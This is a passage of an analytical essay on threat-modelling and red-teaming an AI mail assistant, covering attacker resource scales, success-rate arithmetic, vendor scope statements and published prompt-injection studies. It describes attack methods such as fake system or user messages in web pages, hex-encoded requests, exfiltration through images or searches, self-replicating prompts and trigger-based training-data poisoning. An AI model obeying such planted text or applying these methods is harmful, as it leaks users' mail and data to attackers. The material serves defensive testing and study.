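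An operational objective is roughly a statement that an outcome must not happen. For the outcome in the worked tree, the objective is "An employee's mail must not leave the company without consent." The proposal also supports the access filter, because Allahbakhsh and colleagues accept a finding only if the attacker's route is feasible under the threat model. Changing the model's weights therefore counts if the attacker has gained access to where the vendor stores them, but not if the attacker is an ordinary outside user.

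They give five possible verdicts, which would make a useful last line in each record:

- A confirmed penetration violates an objective by a feasible route.
- A conditional one does so only under certain settings or permissions.
- A behavioural susceptibility means that the attacker influenced the system without violating an objective.
- A model failure that isn't a security problem has no feasible attacker behind it.
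- No observed penetration means that the tested scenarios failed, and nothing more.

The proposal is supported by argument and an invented example, but no experiment. Its central definition is also too narrow for the whole mail assistant, because it requires behaviour shaped by a learned model. It therefore excludes an engineer who copies the logs without touching the model. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want ordinary penetration testing to continue alongside their version, so they wouldn't ignore the engineer, but a team that adopted only the new definition might overlook this attack.

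### Working upwards from the catalogue

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that starting from possible impacts rather than attack strategies makes useful findings more likely. They base this on experience with over 100 products, not a controlled comparison, but the reasoning is plausible because a team that starts from techniques can spend weeks getting a model to produce rude output that harms nobody.

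The weakness of this order is that analysts build no tree for a harm they didn't imagine, so they don't look for the techniques that cause it. Shostack warns that without the right roots an analyst could miss entire groups of attacks, and that an analyst can't know how many branches a tree should have. Van hamme and colleagues admit that their trees are only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues used. They add that the structure helps the analyst fix gaps, because it shows which objectives and harms a newly published technique affects. This works only for harms that are already in one of the trees.

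To remedy this, the analyst makes a second pass in the opposite direction, starting from the catalogue. For every technique that appears in no tree, the analyst asks who could use it on this product and what it would achieve. This may add a leaf, an outcome, or an adversary missing from the access table. If it adds nothing, the analyst writes down why. For example, techniques that alter the physical surroundings achieve nothing against the mail assistant, because it has no cameras or other sensors.

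This pass would add a leaf to the worked tree. MITRE lists a technique called "Publish Hallucinated Entities", in which an attacker finds names or addresses that models tend to invent and registers them. If the mail assistant invents a plausible address for a supplier and the attacker has registered it, the next message to that supplier goes to the attacker. The attacker doesn't have to steer the model, so this route avoids the AND node on which the outside author's attack seemed to depend. The attacker doesn't even have to email the employee. The employee still has to confirm the message, but may well do so if they expect to write to that supplier.

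The catalogue also lists "LLM Prompt Self-Replication", in which planted text makes a model repeat that text in its output, so that it spreads to other models. The outcome table includes an unapproved email to one colleague, but not a message that passes from assistant to assistant until most of the company's assistants are following a stranger's instructions. This outcome should have its own row, because the vendor might need to shut the whole service down to stop it. Extending the confirmation step to internal mail would slow the spread.

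The analyst can find missing adversaries in reports of real attacks as well as in a catalogue. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention research showing that someone watching encrypted traffic from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot could reconstruct the answers from the lengths of the pieces they arrived in, without exploiting any weakness in the model. The mail assistant's access table has no row for the connection between the employee and the vendor, and no column for a person who can watch it, such as the operator of a hotel's wireless network. That person could reconstruct the assistant's summaries and learn what is in an employee's mail, without access to anything currently in the table.

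Many catalogued techniques cause no harm by themselves. Searching a company's technical blog, for instance, only gives an attacker knowledge. The analyst can attach such techniques as notes to the leaves they make easier, which covers much of the catalogue quickly. MITRE dates every entry, so when a new version comes out, the team needs to review only new or changed entries.

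## Ranking the threats and deciding which adversaries to leave out

A teenager and a criminal gang are both in the outside author's column of the outcome table because they have the same access. But the gang can hire someone who writes convincing injections, send thousands of messages and keep trying for months. To rank the threats, the team now has to consider these differences in skill, money, time and staff.

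The table itself shouldn't change. If its entries depended on resources, the team couldn't tell whether an adversary is unable to cause an outcome because it has no access that leads there, or only because it lacks the resources.

### RAND's five levels of attacker

RAND, an American research institute, published one scale for attackers' resources in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on how to stop people stealing advanced models. The scale sorts attacks into five levels of operational capacity (OC).

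| Level | Kind of operation | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists with a state's help | A year | $10 million |
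| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

Each level includes the capacities of the levels below it. OC3 covers both crime syndicates and insiders, who have much less money and expertise but far more access. RAND put them together because defending against either takes a similar investment. That makes sense for planning a budget, but an analysis by access needs to keep resources and access separate. The mail assistant's team should use the scale for resources only. A vendor engineer acting alone would then be OC1 or OC2, and the access table would list the access that still makes that engineer dangerous.

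RAND also lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and military takeover. Each vector has a feasibility score from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for attackers at each level. The score is a rough estimate of how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. An operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. The score also takes into account whether the attacker would be willing to try, and it is based on the most capable attacker at that level.

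The scores are a rounded summary of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about state attackers, and most thought the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain. A score of 4 therefore doesn't mean that an attack is twice as likely as one scored 2. If a team multiplies these scores by a score for harm, the result can be mistaken for a measurement.

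RAND's five security levels (SL) correspond to the five kinds of attacker. A defence against a vector belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that vector. For example, eight vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so only the top two levels need defences against them. The definitions are worded more cautiously at higher levels. A system at SL1 can "likely thwart" amateurs, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations by the most capable states.

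The list covers only the theft of weights and leaves out prompt injection unless it makes the product run code, so it doesn't help with most of the mail assistant's outcomes. But it does show that the table's eight outcomes are missing one, "The model's weights reach an outsider." The entry would be "no control" for the vendor engineer and "sandbox" for the component supplier.

### What RAND has changed since

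*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It keeps the five attacker levels but lists 44 attack vectors, six of them new. The new ones include shoulder surfing and getting employees to talk, which matter because a valuable idea, unlike a model's weights, can be passed on in a short conversation.

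The 2026 report gives weights and know-how separate security levels, so a company might aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how. This suggests that a product shouldn't have a single rating for the attacker it resists. The mail assistant's vendor might reasonably aim to stop a crime syndicate from getting customers' mail, but aim to stop only an amateur from wasting computing.

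Experts in the 2026 study thought even amateurs could use several of the vectors, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes, so they take little skill. A team that ranks threats by sophistication would put these vectors at the bottom.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe collecting yes-or-no judgements of feasibility from experts and converting the totals to a five-point scale. A middling score could therefore mean that the experts disagreed, rather than that they all expected the attack to work half the time. Anyone using such scores should find out how the researchers produced them.

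### Capability and effort on separate scales

*Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication* (Mayrhofer, Mohan and Sigg, 2020) covers how phones recognise their owners, for example by PIN, fingerprint or gait. It rates attackers on two scales instead of one.

The capability scale runs from an ordinary user (C1), through a developer who knows how the system works but has no keys or special access (C2), to the manufacturer, owner or operator, who may have the keys (C3). The effort scale runs from an individual's resources (E1) to an organisation's (E2) and a nation state's (E3). Effort limits how many attempts an attacker can make, for example how many PINs they can guess.

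With two scales, an analyst can describe an attacker who has the keys but almost no resources (C3, E1) and may be certain to succeed. RAND's single scale groups this person with crime syndicates. But the capability scale still mixes knowledge with access, since C2 differs from C1 only in what the attacker knows. For the mail assistant, I would replace the capability scale with the columns of the access table and keep the effort scale.

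Mayrhofer and colleagues reviewed many proposed methods and found that researchers had often tested them against weak adversaries or none. One voice recognition system identified speakers among 17 people with over 95% accuracy, but nobody in the test tried to fool it. At the other extreme, a gait recognition study hired professional actors to imitate 15 people with similar builds.

They assume that an attacker with enough capability and effort can break any method, and advise designers to name the weakest adversary they expect to succeed. This is good advice for AI products too. For the outcome "A company's stored requests reach an outsider", the weakest adversary is one vendor engineer with a few minutes of free time. Knowing this tells a customer more than a list of the powerful attackers the product is supposed to resist.

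### One attempt and a hundred attempts

The outside author can try again for almost nothing, and this affects the ranking more than most teams would expect. Suppose that the assistant reads a hostile email with probability 0.9, obeys it with probability 0.05 if it reads it, and gets the mail out past the controls with probability 0.5 if it obeys. These figures are invented. The chance that a single email succeeds is

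0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0225,

or about one in 44. If *p* is the chance of success per attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. For 100 emails, this gives

1 − 0.9775¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

The attacker's chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 31st email. A company with 500 employees has more than enough inboxes for this, and the attacker may not care whose mail leaks.

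Improving the model helps less than one might expect from the single-attempt figure. If the vendor halves the chance per email that the assistant obeys, the chance of success over 100 emails falls only from 0.90 to 0.68. To cut it to 0.10, the vendor would have to reduce the chance per email to about one in 950, less than a twentieth of the original.

RAND gives a similar warning about its feasibility scores. Each score covers a single operation, so if many attackers at that level try, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher.

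The attempts probably won't be independent, though, so the estimate could be too high or too low. The 0.05 might mean that one hostile text in twenty always works on this model and the others never do. An attacker who picks one text and sends 100 copies then has about a 0.05 probability of success, because the copies all succeed or fail together. Likewise, the 0.5 might reflect the team's uncertainty about a single setting, such as whether the answer window loads outside pictures. If the setting is safe, no number of emails will get the mail out that way, so the total can't exceed 0.5. Employees may also report the first few emails, and the IT department then blocks the rest.

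A competent attacker will not keep sending a text that fails, and may find one that works before emailing the victim by rehearsing on a similar public model or on an account they have bought. The chance per email is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and five emails give a 0.95 chance of at least one success if the other two steps are still independent. The same average of one success in 44 attempts can therefore describe an attacker who will probably never succeed or one who will probably succeed within a day.

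For this reason, the team can't rank threats by reported success rates alone. It also needs to know whether the testers repeated one text or kept changing it, and how many attempts a real attacker could make. A 2% chance of bribing an engineer is much less worrying than a 2% chance per email, because an attacker could send 100 emails but would probably be arrested before offering bribes to 100 engineers.

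### Putting the threats in order

For each entry in the outcome table, the team can note how many people are in the position to try, what another attempt costs them, and how much harm one success does. Four entries for the mail assistant might look like this, again with invented judgements:

| Threat | Who could try | Cost of another attempt | Harm from one success | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
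| Outside author obtains an employee's mail | Anyone with an email address | Almost nothing | One mailbox | High |
| Vendor engineer passes stored requests to an outsider | About 30 people | Dismissal, perhaps prison | Requests from many companies | High |
| Signed-in user obtains a colleague's mail | The customer's own employees | Some risk of dismissal | One mailbox, seen by a colleague | Medium |
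| Outside author trains a rival model on emailed answers | Anyone with an email address | Many more confirmations by employees | A poor copy of the model | None |

The first two threats have the same priority for opposite reasons. Probably nobody has a good estimate of how often engineers betray their employers, so a formula would only make a guess look precise. It seems better to sort the threats by harm first, then use likelihood to move them up or down. Where a judgement is close, the team can check whether moving the threat up one place would change what it does, since otherwise the order doesn't matter.

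The team can now dismiss the last threat because it needs so many confirmations. The team should record that reason, since the judgement would change if the vendor removed the confirmation step.

Some attacks would raise an alarm before they did much harm. Resetting an employee's password, for example, will probably alert the IT department within the hour. Such early detection lowers the priority of outcomes that take days, such as copying a large document index, but hardly affects those that take minutes.

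### Stating who is out of scope

No product can resist every adversary at a reasonable cost. RAND's top security level protects know-how with measures that include travel restrictions and on-site housing for researchers, which would be absurd for a firm that sells a mail assistant. The vendor therefore has to exclude some adversaries from its security promises, and it should tell customers which ones.

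"In scope" and "out of scope" are too crude because there is an important middle case. The product may *withstand* an adversary, which means that the controls should prevent the outcome. It may only *detect* the adversary, which means that the vendor expects to notice and respond but can't prevent the first harm. Or it may *not resist* the adversary at all. Each promise should name an outcome and a level of resources. A draft for the mail assistant might be:

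| Adversary | Resources | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Outside author | Up to OC3 | Withstand attempts to obtain mail |
| Signed-in user | One person | Withstand attempts to obtain colleagues' mail; detect bulk copying of answers |
| Customer administrator | One person | Withstand attempts on other companies' data; no resistance within their own company |
| Component supplier | One firm | Detect a connector that contacts unfamiliar servers |
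| Vendor engineer | One person | Detect access to customers' data |
| Two vendor engineers together | Any | No resistance |
| Any adversary | OC4 or OC5 | No resistance |

The team should check every promise against the outcome table. A promise to "withstand" an attack is false if the table lists "no control" for it, and this draft makes two such promises. The outside author can leak mail through images if the answer window loads them, and the signed-in user can have a colleague's mail sent internally without confirmation. The vendor has to close both routes before it publishes the statement. Even then, the first promise would fail if the calculation's figures were accurate, because an amateur, let alone a syndicate, can easily send 100 emails.

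A promise to detect an attack needs a similar check. According to the access table, the vendor engineer can write to the logs as well as read them, so an engineer who steals mail could delete the evidence. To detect the theft, the vendor would have to keep a record of engineers' access where those engineers can't alter it, and someone would have to read it.

### The EU code and Anthropic's policy

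The EU asks developers of the most advanced models for something similar. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed the part on safety and security.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to define a "Security Goal" that specifies which threat actors their security measures should protect against. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and "other expected threat actors", and must take account of the current and expected capabilities of the company's models. The company must also explain to the EU's AI Office how its measures meet the goal, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's 2024 report.

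The requirement to identify whom the measures should stop is useful but incomplete. It doesn't explicitly require a list of attackers they won't stop, so readers may have to infer the exclusions. It also doesn't name states, although they are the attackers companies are most likely to find too expensive to resist.

The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief could download the better model instead. That reasoning doesn't apply to an attacker who wants customers' mail, which can't be obtained by downloading a public model.

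Anthropic has been more explicit about exclusions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) left state programmes that specifically target the company, and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, out of its ASL-3 security standard. The stated reason was that further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't add much to these groups' ability to do harm. In May 2025, according to its version history, Anthropic also widened the explicit exclusion for insiders from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. When Anthropic applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 that month, it described the security measures as protecting the model's weights against non-state attackers.

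Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could automate AI research, the industry recommendation covers malicious insiders, up to and including a company's chief executive, and users backed by "top-tier states". A customer who reads only the recommendations could easily mistake them for promises, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. Its own plans for these models include research on defending against the best-resourced attackers, and comprehensive logs of AI development that AI systems search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders.

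The recommendation also says that resisting such attackers would probably take security roughly at RAND's SL4. By RAND's definition, SL4 stops most *standard* operations by leading state hackers, and only SL5 addresses the most capable states' top-priority operations. A state might well give top priority to stealing a model that can automate AI research. Citing a security level therefore makes the scope clear only to readers who know what that level leaves out.

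### Do exclusions hide the worst cases?

A sceptic can object that companies tend to exclude the adversaries who could do the most harm. States and senior insiders are expensive to resist, so companies have a strong incentive to exclude them and then report meeting their own standards. The objection is stronger because Anthropic widened its exclusion in the same month that it first applied its standard to a model.

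I think the objection is right about the incentive but wrong about the remedy. A company that states no exclusions still has attackers it can't stop, and its customers will find out which ones only after an attack. Outsiders can criticise Anthropic's change because Anthropic published it. A customer who knows that the mail assistant isn't protected against two colluding engineers can choose not to connect the board's mailboxes to it, or choose another product.

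The reply works only if "out of scope" means that the vendor promises no protection against an adversary, while the team continues to analyze it. Excluded adversaries should keep their columns in the outcome table to show what they could bring about. The scope statement should also give the reason for each exclusion, because a reason that works for one product may fail for another. Anthropic argued that its model would add little to a state's ability to do harm. The mail assistant's vendor can't make that argument, because an intelligence agency would gain a great deal from a minister's mail. The vendor excludes such an agency because it lacks the resources to resist one, and a ministry should know that before it buys the product.

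### Are AI tools making weak attackers stronger?

RAND's levels describe operations rather than people, so an operation run by an amateur whose AI agent does a professional's work belongs at OC2. If this is becoming common, many 2024 feasibility scores for the bottom levels are probably too low.

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, provide the most direct evidence. In an earlier RAND study, people attempted hacking exercises using chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder exercises in eight hours. The researchers then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, an AI agent, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every one in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge,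 and a person intervened only when a process got stuck. RAND's amateur, with a budget of $1,000 and several days, would have had enough money and time to do the same.

In these exercises, nobody was watching for attacks or responding to them. The exercises also didn't measure how much the same tools help defenders. Sperisen and colleagues mention both limits and want future tests to include active defenders. The results are strong evidence that amateurs can now exploit unpatched machines, but weaker evidence about companies with competent security staff.

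Counts of exploited software flaws don't show who exploited the flaws, so they can't establish whether amateurs are among the attackers. The number could rise because the same professionals are working faster.

The levels also differ in more than skill. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, lists a shortage of experts among the things that have held back large cyberattacks, along with the difficulty of predicting an attack's effects and attackers' own secrecy rules. An AI agent can supply some expertise, but it can't give an amateur a state's legal protection or a friend inside the company.

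For the mail assistant, AI tools don't change any entry in the access table. An outside author with a capable agent still has no account and can't open the logs. But the agent can write and test hundreds of different emails, which increases both the number of attempts and the chance that one works. The vendor should probably assume that an amateur outside author now has the skill of an OC2 attacker, and check that assumption whenever a more capable model becomes available.

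## Testing the analysis from each adversary's position

Each entry in the outcome table is a prediction a team can test. For example, the entry "confirmation or address rule" means that an outside author can't get an employee's mail out of the company while both controls work. To check this, the vendor gives testers only the access a stranger has and lets them try.

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that people who test AI systems should copy ordinary security testers, who agree on written rules with the system's owner before they begin. The rules set out the scope, the adversary to imitate and what the testers will deliver. Sinha and colleagues advise testers to define the adversary as specifically as possible and keep to that definition. Testers can easily drift from it. For example, a tester imitating an outside author might work for the vendor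 and check the logs to see why an email failed, which gives them information an outside author wouldn't have.

### Turning an entry into a test

For the outside author and leaked mail, the rules might look like this:

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Access | An email address and a website outside the company; no account |
| Knowledge | The system prompt and a description of the controls |
| Victim | An invented employee whose mailbox contains a marked message |
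| Success | The marked text reaches a machine outside the company without the employee's informed consent |
| Attempts | 100 emails, using at least 20 different texts |
| Controls | All working, then the whole test again with each one switched off |

A second person should play the employee, working through a list of ordinary tasks without knowing which emails are hostile. If the tester also plays the employee, they can tell the assistant to obey the hostile email, and the test then measures what a stranger and a signed-in user could do together.

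A program can check whether the marked text got out. Other outcomes, such as a false summary, need judgement. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, combined the two approaches in a public competition with 41 scenarios. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final answer on criteria such as whether it hid the attack from the user. In 32 scenarios an attack had to pass both checks. *Divide and Inject* (2026) gives its automatic judge a similar written rule, under which an attack succeeds only if the agent acts on the hostile text, though the action need not match the attacker's request exactly.

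The rules have to set the number of attempts and define what counts as one. Competitors could try a text and see how the agent reacted before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 tries and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3% of tries but 13% of submissions, so a team that counts only submissions can make the same attackers look four times as successful.

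Failed attacks are worth recording in detail. According to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), WASP, a test suite for web agents, separates partial progress from completion of the attacker's goal. The mail assistant's testers could likewise note whether the assistant read each email, whether it obeyed, and whether the resulting mail got past the controls. The team could then replace the three invented probabilities in the earlier ranking example with measured ones.

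Other columns need different tests. The team doesn't need 100 attempts to learn whether a vendor engineer can open the logs. It is more useful to test the vendor's promise to detect such access by having an engineer open a planted record and measuring how long it takes anyone to notice. For the component supplier, the team could install a connector that sends copies of invented mail to an unfamiliar server.

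These tests call for people with different skills. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of research on ordinary security testing and AI testing. None of the 69 papers on ordinary security testing described an attack on an AI component. All 99 papers on AI testing did, but none reported scanning for or exploiting weaknesses in conventional software. A vendor that hires only AI specialists will probably test thoroughly from the outside author's position but skip the engineer's.

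### Custom GPTs from three positions

Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) came close to testing a product from each adversary's position in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*. GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that people build by adding instructions, files and tools, and can publish in OpenAI's store. The researchers attacked the 96 top-ranked GPTs from three positions, which they call vantage points. One attacker can only type into the chat, another controls outside content that the GPT's tools fetch, and a third can add files to the GPT's knowledge.

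The attackers had two goals. One was to make a GPT reveal hidden information, meaning its instructions or the details of its tools and files. The other was to make it misuse a tool, by drawing a violent picture, listing the top-level folders of the machine that runs its Python code, or finding and summarising an erotic story. Wu and colleagues combined positions and goals into five attack paths. These are the success rates for plain requests, with no special tricks:

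| Position | Revealing hidden information | Misusing a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chat text | Instructions 80.2%; tools and files 100% | 40.5% |
| Outside content | Tools and files 100% | 92.2% |
| Uploaded knowledge | Not one of the five paths | 95.4% |

The misuse figures cover 153 combinations of a GPT and a tool. When a plain typed request failed, Wu and colleagues tried 12 more elaborate versions from the research literature. Two well-known jailbreaks never worked. The best method, which disguised the request in hexadecimal code, succeeded in 75.8% of the remaining cases.

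The testers who planted text also had the chat, so their results don't show that a stranger who plants text is far more dangerous than a user who types. To test outside content, they put the request in a program on their own computer, such as a code editor, let ChatGPT's desktop app read it, and told the GPT to do what it said. To test uploaded knowledge, they put the request in a document and again told the GPT to follow it. For the mail assistant, the equivalent attacker is a signed-in user who adds a file. An outside author can't tell the assistant to follow the planted text, and has to succeed with an employee who asked for something else.

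The 95.4% knowledge result also doesn't show that one user could attack another. Wu and colleagues treat files from both the builder and users as knowledge, because a GPT stores them in the same folder. That is reasonable for studying how a file affects the model, but a file that someone uploads to their own chat presumably reaches nobody else.

The rates are also higher because the testers tried each attack three times and recorded a success if any try worked. If the tries were independent and all GPTs equally resistant, 40.5% would correspond to about 16% per try, and 92.2% to about 57%. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. The paper also says that the researchers reported only results that were consistent across runs, which conflicts with counting a single success in three tries.

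The 75.8% for the best typed attack also can't be compared directly with the 92.2% for outside content, because the elaborate typed versions were tried only on the 91 combinations that had already resisted a plain request, while the planted text was tried on all 153. Adding back the 62 plain successes gives the hexadecimal method 131 out of 153, or 85.6%. If the attacker uses whichever version works best on each tool, at least 136 succeed, or 88.9%. Outside content succeeded in 141 cases. A persistent user with only the chat window therefore did nearly as well, though with more tries.

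One comparison is valid because it used the same plain requests, the same GPTs and the same number of tries. The requests worked in 40.5% of cases when typed and in over 90% when the GPT read them from a document. Wu and colleagues think the defences are weaker against instructions that don't come from the user's own message, which seems plausible, since the message typed in the document case looked harmless. The mail assistant's vendor should therefore test whether a signed-in user can get a forbidden letter written by putting the request in a shared document and asking the assistant to follow it.

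Wu and colleagues also rebuilt some of the GPTs with added warnings in their instructions and repeated the same attacks. The misuse rates fell to between 0% and 19%. With the warnings, outside content was the most successful path for all three tools, ahead of uploaded knowledge, so the ranking of the adversaries' positions depends on the defence. However, an attacker who knew about the warnings would write new attacks.

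### One web page against a browser's assistant

Perplexity commissioned Trail of Bits to audit the assistant in its Comet browser before launch, and the audit kept much closer to an outsider's position. In *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, the adversary controls only web pages, and the user makes only ordinary requests, such as asking the assistant to summarise one of those pages.

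The auditors divided the product into two trust zones. The user's computer holds browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, while Perplexity's servers hold the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching its history carry data between these zones, which told the auditors where to look. They then fixed a single outcome, that the user's Gmail messages reach the attacker's server, and built five working attacks from four techniques:

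- instructions that pose as directions for summarising the page
- fake security checks
- fake system messages
- fake messages from the user

One attack used two pages. The first contained text, written as if by the user, that authorised the assistant to share personal information with the second.

The audit reports no success rates, but its purpose didn't require them, because one working attack is enough to show that an attacker in a given position can bring about an outcome. One success doesn't show how often the attack would work, so the five demonstrations can't be ranked against the custom-GPT percentages. Perplexity's security lead says the company closed the gaps before launch.

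Two zones are a rather coarse picture of a browser, because Gmail and the attacker's page are both websites open on the user's computer. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* uses four: the chat, the servers that run the model, each website the user visits, and the wider internet. With these zones, the Comet attack has three steps. Hostile text enters the chat, mail from Gmail enters the chat, and the mail is sent to the attacker's server. A test that records which steps happened can show that a defence stopped the last one even though the assistant was still following the attacker's instructions.

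The same work produced harms that a test for leaked mail would have counted as failed attacks. In one attack, the assistant told the user something false. In another, it silently signed the user in to the attacker's account, where the user might then enter private information. Each row of the outcome table therefore needs its own success rule, even if the testers send the same emails for several rows.

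It also revealed a way to leak data that the mail assistant's analysis has missed so far. Trail of Bits had the assistant it tested search Google for the stolen text together with unusual words. Website owners can monitor searches for such words through a Google service. The mail assistant's address rule limits which pages it can open but not what it can search for. If this works against the mail assistant, the outside author's entry for leaked mail should be "no control", even after the vendor blocks outside pictures.

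### Hostile users and hostile content in 2026

Some developers now report results for the two positions separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, has one section on malicious users and another on prompt injection. In the malicious-user tests, the model acted as a coding agent and refused 90.3% of the time when given 61 forbidden requests ten times each. It refused 85.71% when given 112 harmful tasks to carry out on a computer.

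A request that the model doesn't refuse may still fail as an attack, because the model may do the job badly. A hostile user can also reword a refused request, so the results don't put an upper limit on what such a user could achieve. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards that customers get, but its prompt injection tests include a safeguard that can hand a suspicious request to an older model. We therefore can't tell from the figures whether hostile users or hostile content are in the stronger position, even though both sets of figures come from the same document. Anthropic has since released version 5.2, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a separate section on prompt injection in that version's card too.

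Attack success rates for hostile content vary widely. Chu cites two benchmarks with rates above 60% on leading models, and a study of coding agents that found 50–80%. In the competition, rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models probably explain part of the difference, but the competition also had a stricter rule, since attackers usually had to hide the attack as well as carry it out.

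Unlike a stranger, the competitors in Dziemian and colleagues' study saw the whole conversation before writing the hostile text and knew the exact action they had to cause. The paper therefore describes its results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn. I think this is right about the access but misleading about the success rates, which average over 464 people of very different skill. A few of them produced a disproportionate share of the successes, so a skilled attacker could do much better than the average, even with less information.

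Where the hostile text appears can matter more than the model. In Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 17.8% chance each time would almost certainly succeed within 200, so some cases evidently resisted nearly every attack.

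Later models resist attacks better. According to The Decoder, attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, the firm that ran the competition, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

### Which rates can be compared

| Source | What the attacker could do | What one success rate counts | Rate |
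|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Type in the chat | A GPT and tool, best of three tries | 40.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | Type in the chat and supply a document | A GPT and tool, best of three tries | 92.2% or 95.4% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Write one piece of outside content, having seen the conversation | One try | 0.5% to 8.5%, by model |
| VentureBeat, on Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface | Supply hostile content | One attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
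| The Decoder, on Opus 5 | Supply hostile content | Up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Anthropic, on Mythos 5.1 as a coding agent | Make requests as the user | One run of a request | 9.7% not refused |

Two rates are comparable if the conditions they were measured under differ in only one respect. The rates for plain requests to custom GPTs meet this test when compared by where the text appears. So do the rates for the two Opus models on Gray Swan's benchmark, and those for Opus 4.6 with and without safeguards. The competition allows a rough comparison between models, because most of them faced a similar number of attackers, who saw only disguised model names, but the attackers could choose where to focus their effort.

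Comparisons between rows are mostly worthless. Opus 4.5's 0.5% in the competition is a rate per attempt, while Opus 5's 2.0% allows 15 attempts, so the lower figure isn't necessarily better. At 0.5% per attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 7% of the time. This correction still doesn't account for differences in the attacks and scenarios.

No row shows whether hostile content or a hostile user is more dangerous. To compare them for the mail assistant, the vendor would have to choose one outcome that both could cause, such as an unapproved email to a colleague. It would then test both adversaries against the same version of the product, with the same number of attempts and the same rule for success.

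### Control over training data

These rates don't cover attackers who can change a model's training data or fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). Wu and colleagues left such attacks out because nobody who builds or uses a GPT can alter the underlying model. The competitors controlled only a single piece of outside content. For the mail assistant, the vendor engineer and the supplier of the model file have this kind of access, so the vendor will have to run its own tests.

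Each attempt to test an attacker who can alter the training data takes a complete training run. The rules should specify how many examples the tester may add or change, and whether the tester can also choose the labels or see the other data. The team then trains one copy of the model with the tester's examples and another without them, and gives both the same tasks. Without the second copy, the team could mistake an ordinary error for a successful attack. The tester should also say in advance what should trigger the bad behaviour, because a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a particular phrase will look normal on everything else.

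Training runs are expensive, so the team will have few attempts and a rather imprecise rate. It can start by working out who can get text into the training data at all, which requires no training runs. If the vendor trains new versions on its logs, every signed-in user can, and so can every outside author, because the logs contain the emails that the assistant has read. The access table would then need a row for training data, with "write" in nearly every column.

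### What a failed test leaves open

Suppose the testers send 30 hostile emails and no mail gets out. At the chance of success per email used in the earlier ranking example, all 30 would fail half the time. Even a larger test leaves some doubt. If Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, 129 failed attacks would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

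Attacks aren't a random sample, because attackers look for whatever works, which is sometimes absurd. One of the Comet attacks contained accidental spelling mistakes, and when the auditors corrected them, the assistant recognised the fake warning and ignored it. A tester who had spelled everything correctly would have recorded the attack as a failure and might well have moved on.

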